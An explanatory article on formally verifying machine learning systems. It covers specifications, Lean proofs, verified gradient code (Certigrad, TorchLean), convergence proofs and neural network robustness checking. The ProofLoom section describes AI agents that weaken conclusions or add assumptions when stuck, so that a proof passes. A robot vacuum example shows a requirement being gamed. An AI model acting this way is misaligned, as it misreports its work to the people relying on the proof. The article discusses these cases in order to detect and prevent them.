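# Formal verification of machine learning systems: specifications, calibration and self-verification

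## What it means to prove that a program meets its specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its *specification*, a written statement of what the system must do that is precise enough for someone to prove or refute it. The program meant to satisfy the specification is the *implementation*. Unlike a test, which runs the program on only some inputs, a proof covers every input that the specification mentions, even if there are infinitely many. Probably the best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers proved correct against such a specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) cited seL4 in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* when they argued that it should be possible to build AI systems on verified foundations and to verify the designs of the AI systems as well.

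Machine learning makes it harder to prove that a program meets its specification. A programmer decides each step of a sorting routine, but training a neural network means running code that adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the resulting behaviour line by line, so it is unclear what to prove and about which part of the system. The vocabulary of verification is easiest to learn from a program that doesn't use machine learning.

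### A specification for sorting

Software Foundations' *Sort*, a chapter in a series of online textbooks on verified programming, specifies a sorting function *f* on lists of numbers roughly as follows:

> For every list *l*, the list *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, and *f*(*l*) is in order.

A permutation of a list has the same elements, each the same number of times, in any arrangement. The chapter defines "in order" with three rules. The empty list is in order. Any list with one element is in order. A longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second and the list from the second element onward is in order.

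The implementation is insertion sort. To sort a list, the program sets the first element aside, sorts the rest, and puts the element back in front of the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof uses a lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list this way leaves the list ordered. The program returns the empty list unchanged, which is correct because an empty list is already in order. Now suppose the program's output is in order for every list of length *n*. Given a list of length *n* + 1, the program puts the last *n* elements in order and then inserts the first, so by the lemma the result is in order too. By induction, the output is in order for lists of every length. A similar argument shows that no element is lost or duplicated.

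A *formal proof* is an argument of this kind in which every step is written out and follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so it can be checked mechanically. The theorem covers only the program's output, so a version that took a century to process ten numbers would also satisfy the specification.

### How a proof assistant turns a claim into goals

A *proof assistant* is software in which people, and lately AI systems, write definitions and proofs for a machine to check. The textbook uses Rocq, formerly Coq. Much recent work uses Lean. As Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics* explains, stating a theorem in Lean creates a goal, and the user then gives commands, called tactics, that break the goal into smaller ones or close it. Here is a complete example:

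```
theorem swap (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact hb
  case right => exact ha
```

The first line introduces two propositions, *a* and *b*, assumes a proof of each (`ha` and `hb`), and states the goal, "*b* and *a*". The rule `And.intro` builds a proof of "X and Y" from a proof of X and a proof of Y, so applying it replaces the goal with two, proving *b* and proving *a*. The command `exact hb` closes the first, `exact ha` closes the second, and no goals remain. The sorting specification is also an "and", so its proof can split in the same way, into a goal about permutation and a goal about order. Each of those goals requires induction rather than a single `exact` command.

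The tactics have assembled a *proof term*, an object in Lean's core language, which here is little more than the pair of `hb` and `ha`. Lean passes this term to the *kernel*, the part of the system that checks every proof step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that tactics can be complex and even have bugs because they only propose terms. A faulty tactic usually produces a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check exported proofs independently.

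### What a checked proof takes on trust

An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and users can add more, sometimes unintentionally. For example, Lean treats `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof, as an axiom. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a theorem can carry the editor's blue double check mark while a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. A one-line command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any `sorry`.

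The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proved claim to hold of the real system. For a theorem on its own, this means the soundness of the logic, the kernel's code, any added axioms, and the machine that ran the check. For a theorem about a program that someone intends to run, *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds the compiler that turns Lean into C, the compiler that turns C into machine code, and any hand-written routines that replace verified definitions.

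The kernel that checks proofs can itself have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from July, reports a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug, which is a good reason to use more than one checker, though a single proof term could pass both by exploiting this bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda. The flaw was found by someone looking for it, and a proof of a sorting routine written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger it. When a verified program misbehaves, it therefore usually makes sense to suspect the specification before the kernel.

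### Verification and validation

Take the sorting specification and delete the clause about permutations:

> For every list *l*, the list *f*(*l*) is in order.

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets a specification that requires only that the output be in order. The empty list is in order by definition, so the proof takes one step and the kernel accepts it. Nothing in the trusted base has failed. The program is useless, but it is correct in the only sense that the proof assistant can check.

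*Verification* establishes that a program meets its specification, while *validation* means making sure that the specification describes what people wanted. Russell and colleagues, who call the latter "validity", sum up verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?"

Proof cannot settle the second question, because it compares the specification with what somebody wants, which is not a formal statement. The textbook chapter *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this point: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. This is worth doing because it catches slips, but both versions can share an omission. In the chapter's exercise, students prove that two definitions of "in order" are equivalent, one comparing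 neighbours and the other comparing every pair of positions. Both definitions accept the empty list, so the exercise would never reveal that the specification fails to require the output to be a permutation of the input.

Another check is to look for programs that satisfy the specification but behave differently. *DafnyCert* (2026), a paper on specifications in the verification language Dafny, calls a specification *weak* when two programs can both be proved to meet it and yet give different answers on some permitted input. The order-only specification is weak because, on the list 2, 1, insertion sort returns 1, 2 and the other program returns an empty list. The check is useful, but it doesn't establish whether a specification is right. A specification for a route planner may leave open which of two equally short routes to return, which makes it weak but not wrong. A specification that requires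 descending order when the customer wanted ascending isn't weak, since it permits exactly one output for each list, but that output is wrong whenever the list contains two different numbers.

The problem also occurs outside textbook examples. *DafnyCert* recounts an earlier study of three formally verified distributed systems, in which researchers found faults in the specifications. They used a small patch to switch off request deduplication, which keeps a system from carrying out the same request twice, and the damaged code still passed verification. AI models make the same type of mistake when they write specifications. One problem in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for this task, required pairs of numbers with no common factor. A model wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs in which both numbers were even, so it would have accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. *Intent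 Formalization* (2026) treats translating what a user meant into something a machine can check as an open research problem, and places ordinary tests at the low-effort end of a range that runs up to full logical specifications.

A specification for a system that acts in the world also includes assumptions about its environment. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can still disappoint its owners if φ is false where they use it, and for learning systems most of the difficulty lies in these assumptions. It can also disappoint them if ψ misstates what they want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by emptying its container on the floor and starting again.

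### Three claims about a learning system

Consider a program that learns to label photographs. "We verified it" could mean any of three things.

It could mean that *the training code correctly implements the formulas for training*. A typical training step calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter moved a little, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The formulas are the specification and the code is the implementation, so the task is like verifying a sorting routine, but with harder mathematics. Certigrad, a machine learning system built in Lean, has such a proof. Proving the training code correct doesn't show that the resulting network is any good, because correct code trained on mislabelled photographs can learn the wrong labels.

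Proving that a program meets its specification could mean proving that *the trained network's output has a certain property for every input in a set*. After training, the network is a fixed function *f*, and the claim has the form "for every *x* in *S*, *f*(*x*) has property *P*". For example, *S* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and *P* might be that the label is "stop sign". There are too many of these images to test, but *f* is ordinary arithmetic with known numbers, so the claim is mathematically true or false, whatever data the network learned from.

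Or it could mean that *the model does well on data from the world*, which is what most buyers have in mind. To state it precisely one needs a *distribution*: an assignment of probabilities to the examples that might turn up, here photographs paired with their correct labels. Call it *D*. The *expectation* of a quantity is its average over the possible examples, with each weighted by its probability. Count 1 whenever the model is wrong and 0 whenever it is right, and the expectation of that count is the model's error rate:

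error(*f*, *D*) = the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, when the example (*x*, *y*) comes from *D*.

The code determines *f* but not *D*. For example, a weather program that predicts "no rain" every day has an error rate of 0.02 in a desert where it rains on 2% of days, and 0.6 in a city where it rains on 60% of days. The program is identical in both places, so neither error rate can be derived from the program alone. A faster computer or a cleverer proof would not help, because the derivation also needs a premise about how often it rains.

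People usually supply the premise by collecting data and assuming that the examples are *independent draws* from *D*, meaning that each comes from *D* and knowing some of them gives no further information about the others. Suppose a model's true error rate is 1% or more, and someone tests it on 300 fresh examples. Its chance of getting any single example right is at most 0.99. Because the examples are independent, these chances multiply, so its chance of getting all 300 right is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. An inspector who certifies "error below 1%" only after a perfect score will therefore pass any given bad model less than 5% of the time.

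Statisticians say that a guarantee of this kind holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the tolerated chance of being misled, here 0.05. The probability refers to the random draw of the sample, so if the inspector repeated the test many times with new examples, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would mislead. A particular model with a perfect score does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many bad models people submit.

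The calculation is invalid if the 300 photographs are successive frames of one video, because the multiplication requires independent draws. It is also irrelevant if the customer's photographs come from somewhere else. A proof assistant can check the arithmetic and the theorem behind it, but not whether the examples were independent draws from the distribution that matters, which depends on the cameras, the customers and how someone gathered the data. Russell and colleagues made this point about statistical learning theory as a whole in the article's original 2015 publication. They wrote that the theory's bounds mostly concerned "somewhat unrealistic settings", such as independent draws, and even there needed prohibitively large samples to give meaningful guarantees.

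### The grants of 2015

Two small research grants funded concrete work on these questions in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round of its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

Alex Aiken of Stanford University was one of them, with a recommended $100,813 for *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, according to the institute's page. In the proposal's abstract, Aiken (2015) gave a reason for wanting proofs that is especially relevant to learning software, which is that such systems "seem to degrade gracefully" when the code contains errors. People notice when a bug in a sorting routine leaves a list out of order, but a bug in a learning program may only make the model slightly worse, and nobody knows how good the model should have been. He proposed to write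 and verify several inference algorithms, which update beliefs, represented as a probabilistic model, when observations come in. Each algorithm needed its own definition of correctness because, for example, the junction tree algorithm computes exact answers, while Gibbs sampling produces random draws that only approach the right distribution over time. The standard in every case was the laws of probability, so the proofs would show that the program updated the beliefs correctly, but not whether the initial beliefs were sensible.

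Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, was recommended for $36,750 in funding for *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a project about AI systems that improve themselves. Before such a system replaces itself with a new version, it ought at least to be able to trust that the new version will act safely. If the new version justifies its actions by proofs, the old one has to trust those proofs. This is difficult because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one could prove any action "safe". Logicians had partial solutions on paper. Kumar proposed to build toy agents that used them, to find out how hard this was and to encourage better tools for doing it. It turned out to be harder than he expected.

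The same programme also funded researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, who argued that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions that describe the world badly. They proposed testing each small modification against experience instead. Their objection is strong against guarantees about how a system will perform in the world, but much weaker against a proof that an inference algorithm obeys the laws of probability, because that proof assumes nothing about the world. In slides for a conference at Asilomar, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) called proofs about whole AI systems "premature" because nobody yet knew what the specifications should be.

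## Proving that training code computes what it should

### Why bugs in training code hide

Bugs in training code are hard to recognise even when something has visibly gone wrong. If the error stops falling halfway through training, the code may be computing the gradient wrongly, but the cause could also be noisy examples, a model that doesn't suit the task, a search stuck in a bad region, or accumulated rounding errors. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observed that these other problems are so common that people tend to assume one of them is to blame, so a real bug can remain indefinitely. They cited a report about Theano, a machine learning library that was then almost ten years old, in which a model's error kept shooting up in the middle of training. The Theano team needed various experiments and comparisons with other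 systems before they agreed that a bug was the most likely cause, and nobody had found it when Selsam and colleagues wrote.

Code that uses random numbers is even harder to debug, because a strange result may just be an unlucky draw. Selsam and colleagues describe a developer who needs the average log density of a standard normal distribution at *x*, when *x* itself comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In one dimension the correct formula is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π), but the developer mistakenly writes −½(σ² − μ² + log 2π). The two formulas agree when μ = 0. When μ = 2 and σ = 1, the first gives about −3.4 and the second about 0.6. A developer would normally find the error by estimating the average through simulation, seeing that the formula gives a different value, and rechecking the algebra. It would be easier to have a computer check the algebra before anyone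 trains a model.

### The softplus example

Selsam and colleagues wrote Certigrad in Lean, together with a proof that its gradients are correct. They introduce the method with *softplus*, the function log(1 + exp *x*). The specification is that a program *f* must return the gradient of softplus at *x*, for every real number *x*. The first attempt at an implementation is

*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp *x*).

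To prove that *f* meets the specification, the user tells Lean to expand the definitions and then runs a tactic that applies the standard rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials and sums. This leaves one goal:

1/(1 + exp *x*) = exp *x*/(1 + exp *x*), for every real *x*.

Nobody can prove this, because it is true only at *x* = 0. But the right-hand side is the correct gradient, which the tactic derived from the definition of softplus. If the developer copies it into the program, the proof script that failed before succeeds.

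A test at *x* = 0 would have missed the bug, since both formulas give ½ there. Both are also positive everywhere, so a program using the wrong one to minimise softplus would still move *x* in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. This is the kind of graceful degradation that worried Aiken in his grant proposal.

An ordinary test would also find this bug in softplus. Developers often check a gradient by comparing it with the slope between two nearby points, which takes a minute. At *x* = 1, the wrong formula gives 0.27 where the slope is 0.73. The argument for proof is stronger when the program's output is random, because then no single output has to equal the gradient.

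### Gradients that are right on average

Certigrad works on *stochastic computation graphs*, which are networks of operations, some of which draw random numbers. One example is a *variational autoencoder*, a model that turns an image into a random code and then tries to reconstruct the image from the code. Training minimises the *loss*, which is an average over all the codes the model might draw. Computing this average exactly is usually impractical, so the program draws one code and calculates a gradient from it. This gradient should be *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the gradient of the loss.

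For example, suppose a program draws *x* from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the cost is *x*². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. The program can write *x* as θ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0, and differentiate (θ + ε)² to get 2(θ + ε). If θ = 3, the true gradient is 6. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of ε = −0.5 gives 5, but the average over all draws is exactly 6.

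Certigrad represents each distribution in two ways, one for proving things about these averages and one for running the program. The first is an *expectation operator*, which takes any function and returns the function's average value under the distribution. The second is a *sampler*, which takes the state of a random number generator and returns a draw and the generator's new state. The developer describes each distribution only once, using three building blocks: draw from a basic distribution, return a fixed value, or use the result of one distribution to choose the next. Certigrad defines both representations for each block. For the last block, the expectation operator takes an average of averages, while the sampler makes one draw and uses it to make another. If the two representations match for the basic distributions, such as the normal distribution, they match for every distribution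 that a developer can build. Certigrad assumes the match for the basic distributions without proving it.

The main theorem is that, for every graph *g* and parameter θ that meet certain preconditions,

E[bprop(*g*, θ, *X*)] = ∇ E[cost(*g*, *X*)].

Here *X* is the values at the graph's nodes, "cost" is the sum of the values at the final nodes, E is the average over random draws, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. "Bprop" is the output of *stochastic backpropagation*, Certigrad's procedure for computing a gradient from one set of draws. The left side is therefore the program's average output, and the right side is what that average should be.

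This specification is weak in *DafnyCert*'s sense, since quite different programs satisfy it. In the tiny case above, a program could return *x*²(*x* − θ) instead of 2(θ + ε), and its average would still be 2θ. But at θ = 3 its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, would be 222 instead of 4, so its gradients would be far noisier and training much slower. Certigrad deals with noise by rewriting the graph, and Selsam and colleagues proved that two such rewritings leave the expected loss unchanged. One separates the noise from the parameters, as in θ + ε, and the other replaces part of the random estimate with an exact formula.

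### What the proof forced into the open

Selsam and colleagues started the proof as soon as they had drafted the specification, with a placeholder program that always returned zero. Whenever the proof needed a branch of the program to return a value with a particular average, they wrote code that returned it. They also found that the equation above is false without conditions that an informal statement would leave out. The final theorem has four:

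- The graph is well formed. Each node has its own identifier, and each final node holds a single number.
- The necessary gradients exist, whatever the random draws turn out to be.
- The integrals that define the averages exist.
- The gradient may pass under the integral, so that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

To see how the last condition can fail, draw *x* uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the cost be 1 if *x* is less than θ and 0 otherwise. For almost any draw, changing θ very slightly doesn't change the cost, so the gradient is 0. But the expected cost is θ, and its gradient is 1. A program that averaged the gradients would conclude that θ has no effect. (Certigrad's second condition also rules out this cost, because it jumps when *x* = θ.)

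A user who wants the guarantee for a particular model has to prove that the model meets the conditions. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that does this automatically for simple cases, and it worked on the autoencoder they trained.

After proving a simple version of backpropagation correct, the team wrote a faster one that handles all the parameters together and stores intermediate results for reuse. The new code was short, but trying to prove it equivalent to the simple version revealed one conceptual error and one syntactic error. This is only modest evidence for the method, because nobody checked whether good tests would have caught both errors.

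### The danger of a false axiom

Certigrad doesn't build the real numbers or integration from first principles. It assumes their standard properties as axioms, which saves a great deal of work but means that one careless axiom can ruin everything. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming that *x*/*x* = 1 for every *x*, forgetting to exclude zero. Then

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

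Once 0 = 1 is provable, so is the statement that a buggy program is correct, and the kernel would accept the proof.

The team took this risk deliberately in their first draft, leaving out the conditions about integrals to keep things simple. They thought a developer acting in good faith was very unlikely to exploit the gap by accident. When they later repaired the axioms, they had to add the theorem's third and fourth preconditions but didn't need to change the program.

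Newer projects can mostly avoid this risk because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, now contains proofs of much of the calculus that Certigrad had to assume. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book with accompanying code, proves gradient formulas for convolutions, attention and several complete networks using only Lean's three standard axioms.

### The experiment, and what the theorem leaves out

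To test whether verified code could be fast enough to use, Selsam and colleagues trained the same variational autoencoder in Certigrad and in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Both runs used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the same optimisation method and two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both systems, and Certigrad took only 7% longer per *epoch*, or pass through the data. Lean checks the proof once, before training, so it doesn't slow the program down. Certigrad spends most of its running time multiplying matrices, using a fast library called Eigen. The proof covers neither Eigen nor the rounding of real numbers to a fixed number of digits.

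The theorem doesn't imply that the loss will fall. Suppose the loss is θ², whose gradient is 2θ, and the program subtracts the whole gradient at each step. Starting from θ = 3, it moves to 3 − 6 = −3, then back to 3, and continues to alternate forever. The loss stays at 9 even though every gradient is correct. Even if training converges, the theorem gives no reason to think that it has found a good minimum or that the model will be accurate on new data.

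### Backpropagation through any graph

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a system for running and verifying neural networks in Lean, includes a proof of a similar theorem about *reverse-mode differentiation*, the general name for backpropagation. The network is a graph without loops, and each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication. The graph is *well typed* if the arrays passing between nodes have the shapes that the operations require.

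Backpropagation visits the nodes from last to first. At each node it uses a local rule to work out how much each input contributed to the final result. If several later nodes use the same value, it adds their contributions. For *y* = *x*² + 3*x* at *x* = 2, the square contributes 2*x* = 4 and the other term contributes 3, so the derivative is 7. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3.

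The theorem is that, for any well-typed graph *G* whose operations all have correct local rules, and for any input *x* and vector *s*,

backprop(*G*, *x*, *s*) = D*G*(*x*)ᵀ *s*.

D*G*(*x*) is the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The vector *s* weights the outputs. If the only output is the loss and *s* is 1, the result is the ordinary gradient. The proof combines the local rules using the chain rule, so someone who adds an operation has to prove only that operation's rule.

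This equation, unlike Certigrad's, contains no average. If the graph includes random draws, the theorem gives the exact gradient for those particular draws. Concluding that the gradients are unbiased still requires the condition that the gradient can be moved inside the integral.

The theorem also doesn't show that *G* is the network the programmer intended. George and colleagues describe a common bug in which a program adds a list of biases, one per class, along the wrong axis of a table of scores. If the table is square, the result has the right shape and looks plausible. Backpropagation would then return the correct gradient of the wrong function. TorchLean reduces this risk by making programmers write each expansion of a list to fit a table as an explicit operation, instead of inferring it from the shapes.

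Many networks use *ReLU*, which returns *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. It has slope 0 on the left of zero and slope 1 on the right, so it has no derivative at zero itself. Programs have to return something there, and usually return 0. This seems harmless, but it would make an unconditional theorem false. Consider

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*),

which equals *x* for every number and therefore has derivative 1 everywhere. At *x* = 0, backpropagation uses slope 0 for both terms and returns 0. George and colleagues handle ReLU with a second version of the theorem, which applies at a particular input under explicit side conditions, and they fix what the program does at zero so that it is at least predictable.

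*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* has the same problem, but there it is easier to overlook. Mathlib defines the derivative of a function to be 0 wherever no derivative exists, so that the expression always has a value. One can therefore define a layer's backward pass as Mathlib's derivative and prove it correct in one step, even at zero, but that proof establishes nothing about the generated code. If one of a ReLU layer's 512 inputs is exactly zero, the layer as a whole has no derivative, so Mathlib's value is 0 for all 512 inputs, whereas the code sets only that one input's gradient to 0. The theorem linking the code to the derivative therefore requires every input to the ReLU layer to be nonzero.

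### Proving that training gets somewhere

The oldest convergence theorem for a learning program concerns the *perceptron*, which separates two classes of examples with a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster proved the theorem for an executable program in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025). The perceptron keeps a list of weights *w*, including one for a constant input of 1, and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of *w*·*x*. When it misclassifies an example *x* with label *y*, it adds *y* times *x* to *w*. It stops after a full pass through the examples without mistakes.

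Suppose that some weights *w*\* of length 1 put every example on the correct side with a margin of at least γ, and that no example is longer than *R*. Then the perceptron makes at most (*R*/γ)² updates before it classifies all the training examples correctly. The proof tracks two quantities:

1. Each update increases *w*\*·*w* by at least γ, so after *k* updates *w*\*·*w* is at least *k*γ.
2. Each update increases the squared length of *w* by at most *R*², because the program updates only when *w* is wrong about the example. After *k* updates, the length of *w* is therefore at most √*k* *R*.
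3. Since *w*\* has length 1, *w*\*·*w* can't exceed the length of *w*. So *k*γ ≤ √*k* *R*, which gives *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

With *R* = 10 and γ = 1, for example, the program makes at most 100 updates. If no line separates the classes, it runs forever. The theorem holds regardless of where the examples came from, but only for those examples, so a perceptron that meets this specification could still get every new example wrong.

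For gradient descent, Bryant and colleagues proved three theorems with increasingly strong assumptions. The weakest assumption is that when the parameters move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most *L* times that distance. At each step, the program subtracts 1/*L* times the gradient from the parameters. For the loss θ², *L* is 2, so the program would subtract only half the gradient and could not jump endlessly between 3 and −3. As long as the gradient's length is greater than some tolerance *t*, each step lowers the loss by at least *t*²/(2*L*). The loss can't fall below its minimum, so the program eventually reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most *t*.

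The gradient is also zero at the top of a hill in the loss, so a program that starts there stops immediately and still satisfies the theorem. The second theorem excludes this case by assuming that the gradient is small only when the loss is close to its minimum, and the third assumes that the loss is shaped like a simple bowl. Networks with ReLU generally violate even the weakest assumption, because their gradients can jump when an input crosses zero.

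Others have proved related results in Lean. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) proves that when gradient descent searches for a suitable step length each time, the gradient can't stay above any positive size forever, given a standard bound. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), an automated system checks a convergence theorem for an accelerated form of gradient descent. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* includes a proof that a step with a slightly inaccurate gradient still lowers the loss, though this can't hold at the minimum, where no step lowers it.

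### Convergence with random data

Most training uses noisy gradients, and convergence theorems for noisy gradients typically assume that the gradients are unbiased. Certigrad proves that they are unbiased for each fixed θ, but this doesn't fully establish the assumption, because in training θ depends on earlier random draws. According to *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026), published proofs move from fixed to random θ without comment, while a Lean proof has to state how each new draw relates to the previous ones.

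In the tiny case from earlier, suppose a bug resets the random number generator before every step, so that ε is always 0.5. The program then always uses the gradient 2(θ + 0.5), so it settles at θ = −0.5 instead of the true minimum, θ = 0. Certigrad's theorem would still be true of the gradient procedure, because for each θ the gradient is still unbiased over the possible choices of ε.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, is harder still because each observation depends on the one before. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that *Q-learning* converges in this setting, and describes the proof as the first of its kind. Q-learning keeps a table *q* with an estimate, for each state *s* and action *a*, of the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After taking action *a* in state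 *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, it adds

α [*r* + β · max *q*(*s*′, ·) − *q*(*s*, *a*)]

to the entry *q*(*s*, *a*). Here α is the step size, β is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions available next.

Zhang proves that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under four conditions. First, there are finitely many states and actions. Second, the program chooses actions by a fixed rule. Third, under that rule, it can get from any state and action to any other and doesn't fall into a rigid cycle. Fourth, the step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 2)^ν, for some ν between 2/3 and 1, so the steps shrink slowly enough for the table's values to move any distance but fast enough for the noise to die out.

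The proof looks at the table only at selected checkpoints. Between checkpoints, it splits the noise into a part that averages zero given the past and a part that shrinks quickly. It then applies a special case of a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. Let *z*ₙ ≥ 0 measure the error at checkpoint *n*, and suppose that its expected next value, given the past, is at most

(1 − *T*ₙ) *z*ₙ + *C* *T*ₙ²,

where *C* is a constant, the positive numbers *T*ₙ add up to infinity, and their squares have a finite sum. Then *z*ₙ goes to zero with probability 1. The first term pulls the error down at each checkpoint, and the second limits how much the noise can push it back up.

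Zhang's proof that Q-learning converges goes further than earlier work in Coq and Isabelle, which proved a general convergence theorem by Dvoretzky but did not apply it to Q-learning. It is still far from modern practice. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the table could take impractically long to converge, and it doesn't cover programs that change how they act as they learn or that replace the table with a neural network. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a fixed way of acting is by using a weighted sum of features instead of a table.

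### Errors in published proofs

These formal proofs have also helped check the literature. Zhang argues that convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are especially prone to error, and cites a peer-reviewed paper whose authors later published a correction because a major result was wrong.

Wang and colleagues found many more problems using ProofLoom, a system of AI agents that takes a published algorithm with its theorem and proof and tries to rebuild all three in Lean. It completed 33 projects, covering training methods such as AMSGrad and STORM, and revealed 28 errors or gaps affecting 22 of them. One was in the theory of *sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM, a popular method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. A theorem about SAM assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the parameters doesn't reduce the average loss, but its proof applies this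 assumption to smaller noise. Wang and colleagues give an example with one parameter in which the loss is 0.4 without noise. Noise of size 2 raises the average loss to 0.473, so the assumption holds. The smaller noise used in the proof, of size about 0.75, lowers it to 0.382, so that step fails. The error doesn't mean that SAM works badly, and the theorem can be repaired by making the assumption about the smaller noise instead.

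Lean can confirm that ProofLoom's proofs are valid, but not that they prove the published theorems. An agent that gets stuck can make its task easier by adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion, and Lean will still accept the proof. ProofLoom therefore has a separate AI reviewer that compares each change with the original paper. In a test on 43 obstacles, removing the reviewer increased the number of wrong repairs from one to six. Human experts gave the finished work on 15 of the algorithms average ratings of 6.3 to 6.4 out of 7, well above those for the competing systems. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated mistakes by the AI reviewers could still make a theorem's assumptions or conclusions differ from those in the original paper.

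## Proving properties of a trained network

### The usual query

Many researchers try to prove properties of the trained network *f* rather than of its training code. They usually ask whether *f*(*x*) has a property *P* for every input *x* in a region *S*, as in the earlier stop sign example.

A *verifier* is a program that answers such queries. It may find a *counterexample* (an input in *S* whose output violates *P*), prove that none exists, or run out of time.

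The stop-sign example is a query about *local robustness*, the standard case. In the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) calls a network stable around an input if small changes to the input never change the classification. Researchers write ε for the largest change allowed to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two steps, which people can barely see.

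Researchers try to prove robustness because no one can formally specify which grids of pixels show a cat. They start from a photograph that a person has labelled as a cat and assume that any image within a small distance ε of it shows a cat too. That is reasonable for a tiny ε, but it makes the theorem much narrower than it sounds. The theorem gives no information about a second photograph of the same cat, and it usually doesn't even cover the same photograph shifted one pixel to the left, since the shift changes many pixel values by far more than ε. A robust network can also be wrong. One that labels every image "dog" is stable around every input, much as the program that always returns the empty list satisfies a careless specification of sorting.

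To exclude such networks, researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, gives figures for networks trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for ε = 2/255. For a network with the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These are frequencies on a test set, so extending them to new photographs requires a distributional assumption.

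Some queries specify the required behavior directly, without using closeness between inputs as a stand-in for meaning. One of the contest's tasks includes networks that estimate how many database records match a request, and the specification requires a larger input to produce a larger output. Another uses ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks advise the aircraft how to turn. Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks in terms of the positions and speeds of the aircraft and another one nearby.

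### Interval bounds

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

The specification is that *y* is never more than 1. This is true because one of the two terms is always 0 and the other is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

The simplest way to look for a proof is to compute *interval bounds*, which are a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit, based on the ranges of the units that feed it:

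1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does *x*₂ − *x*₁.
2. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so the output of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
3. *y* is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove that *y* ≤ 1. The calculation assumes both ReLUs can reach 1 together, but the first reaches 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and the second is then 0. Intervals record each unit's range but not how the units' values depend on each other.

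A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. Interval bounds are sound because the real value always lies inside the interval. They are incomplete because the interval may also include values that the network never produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the network is faulty. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

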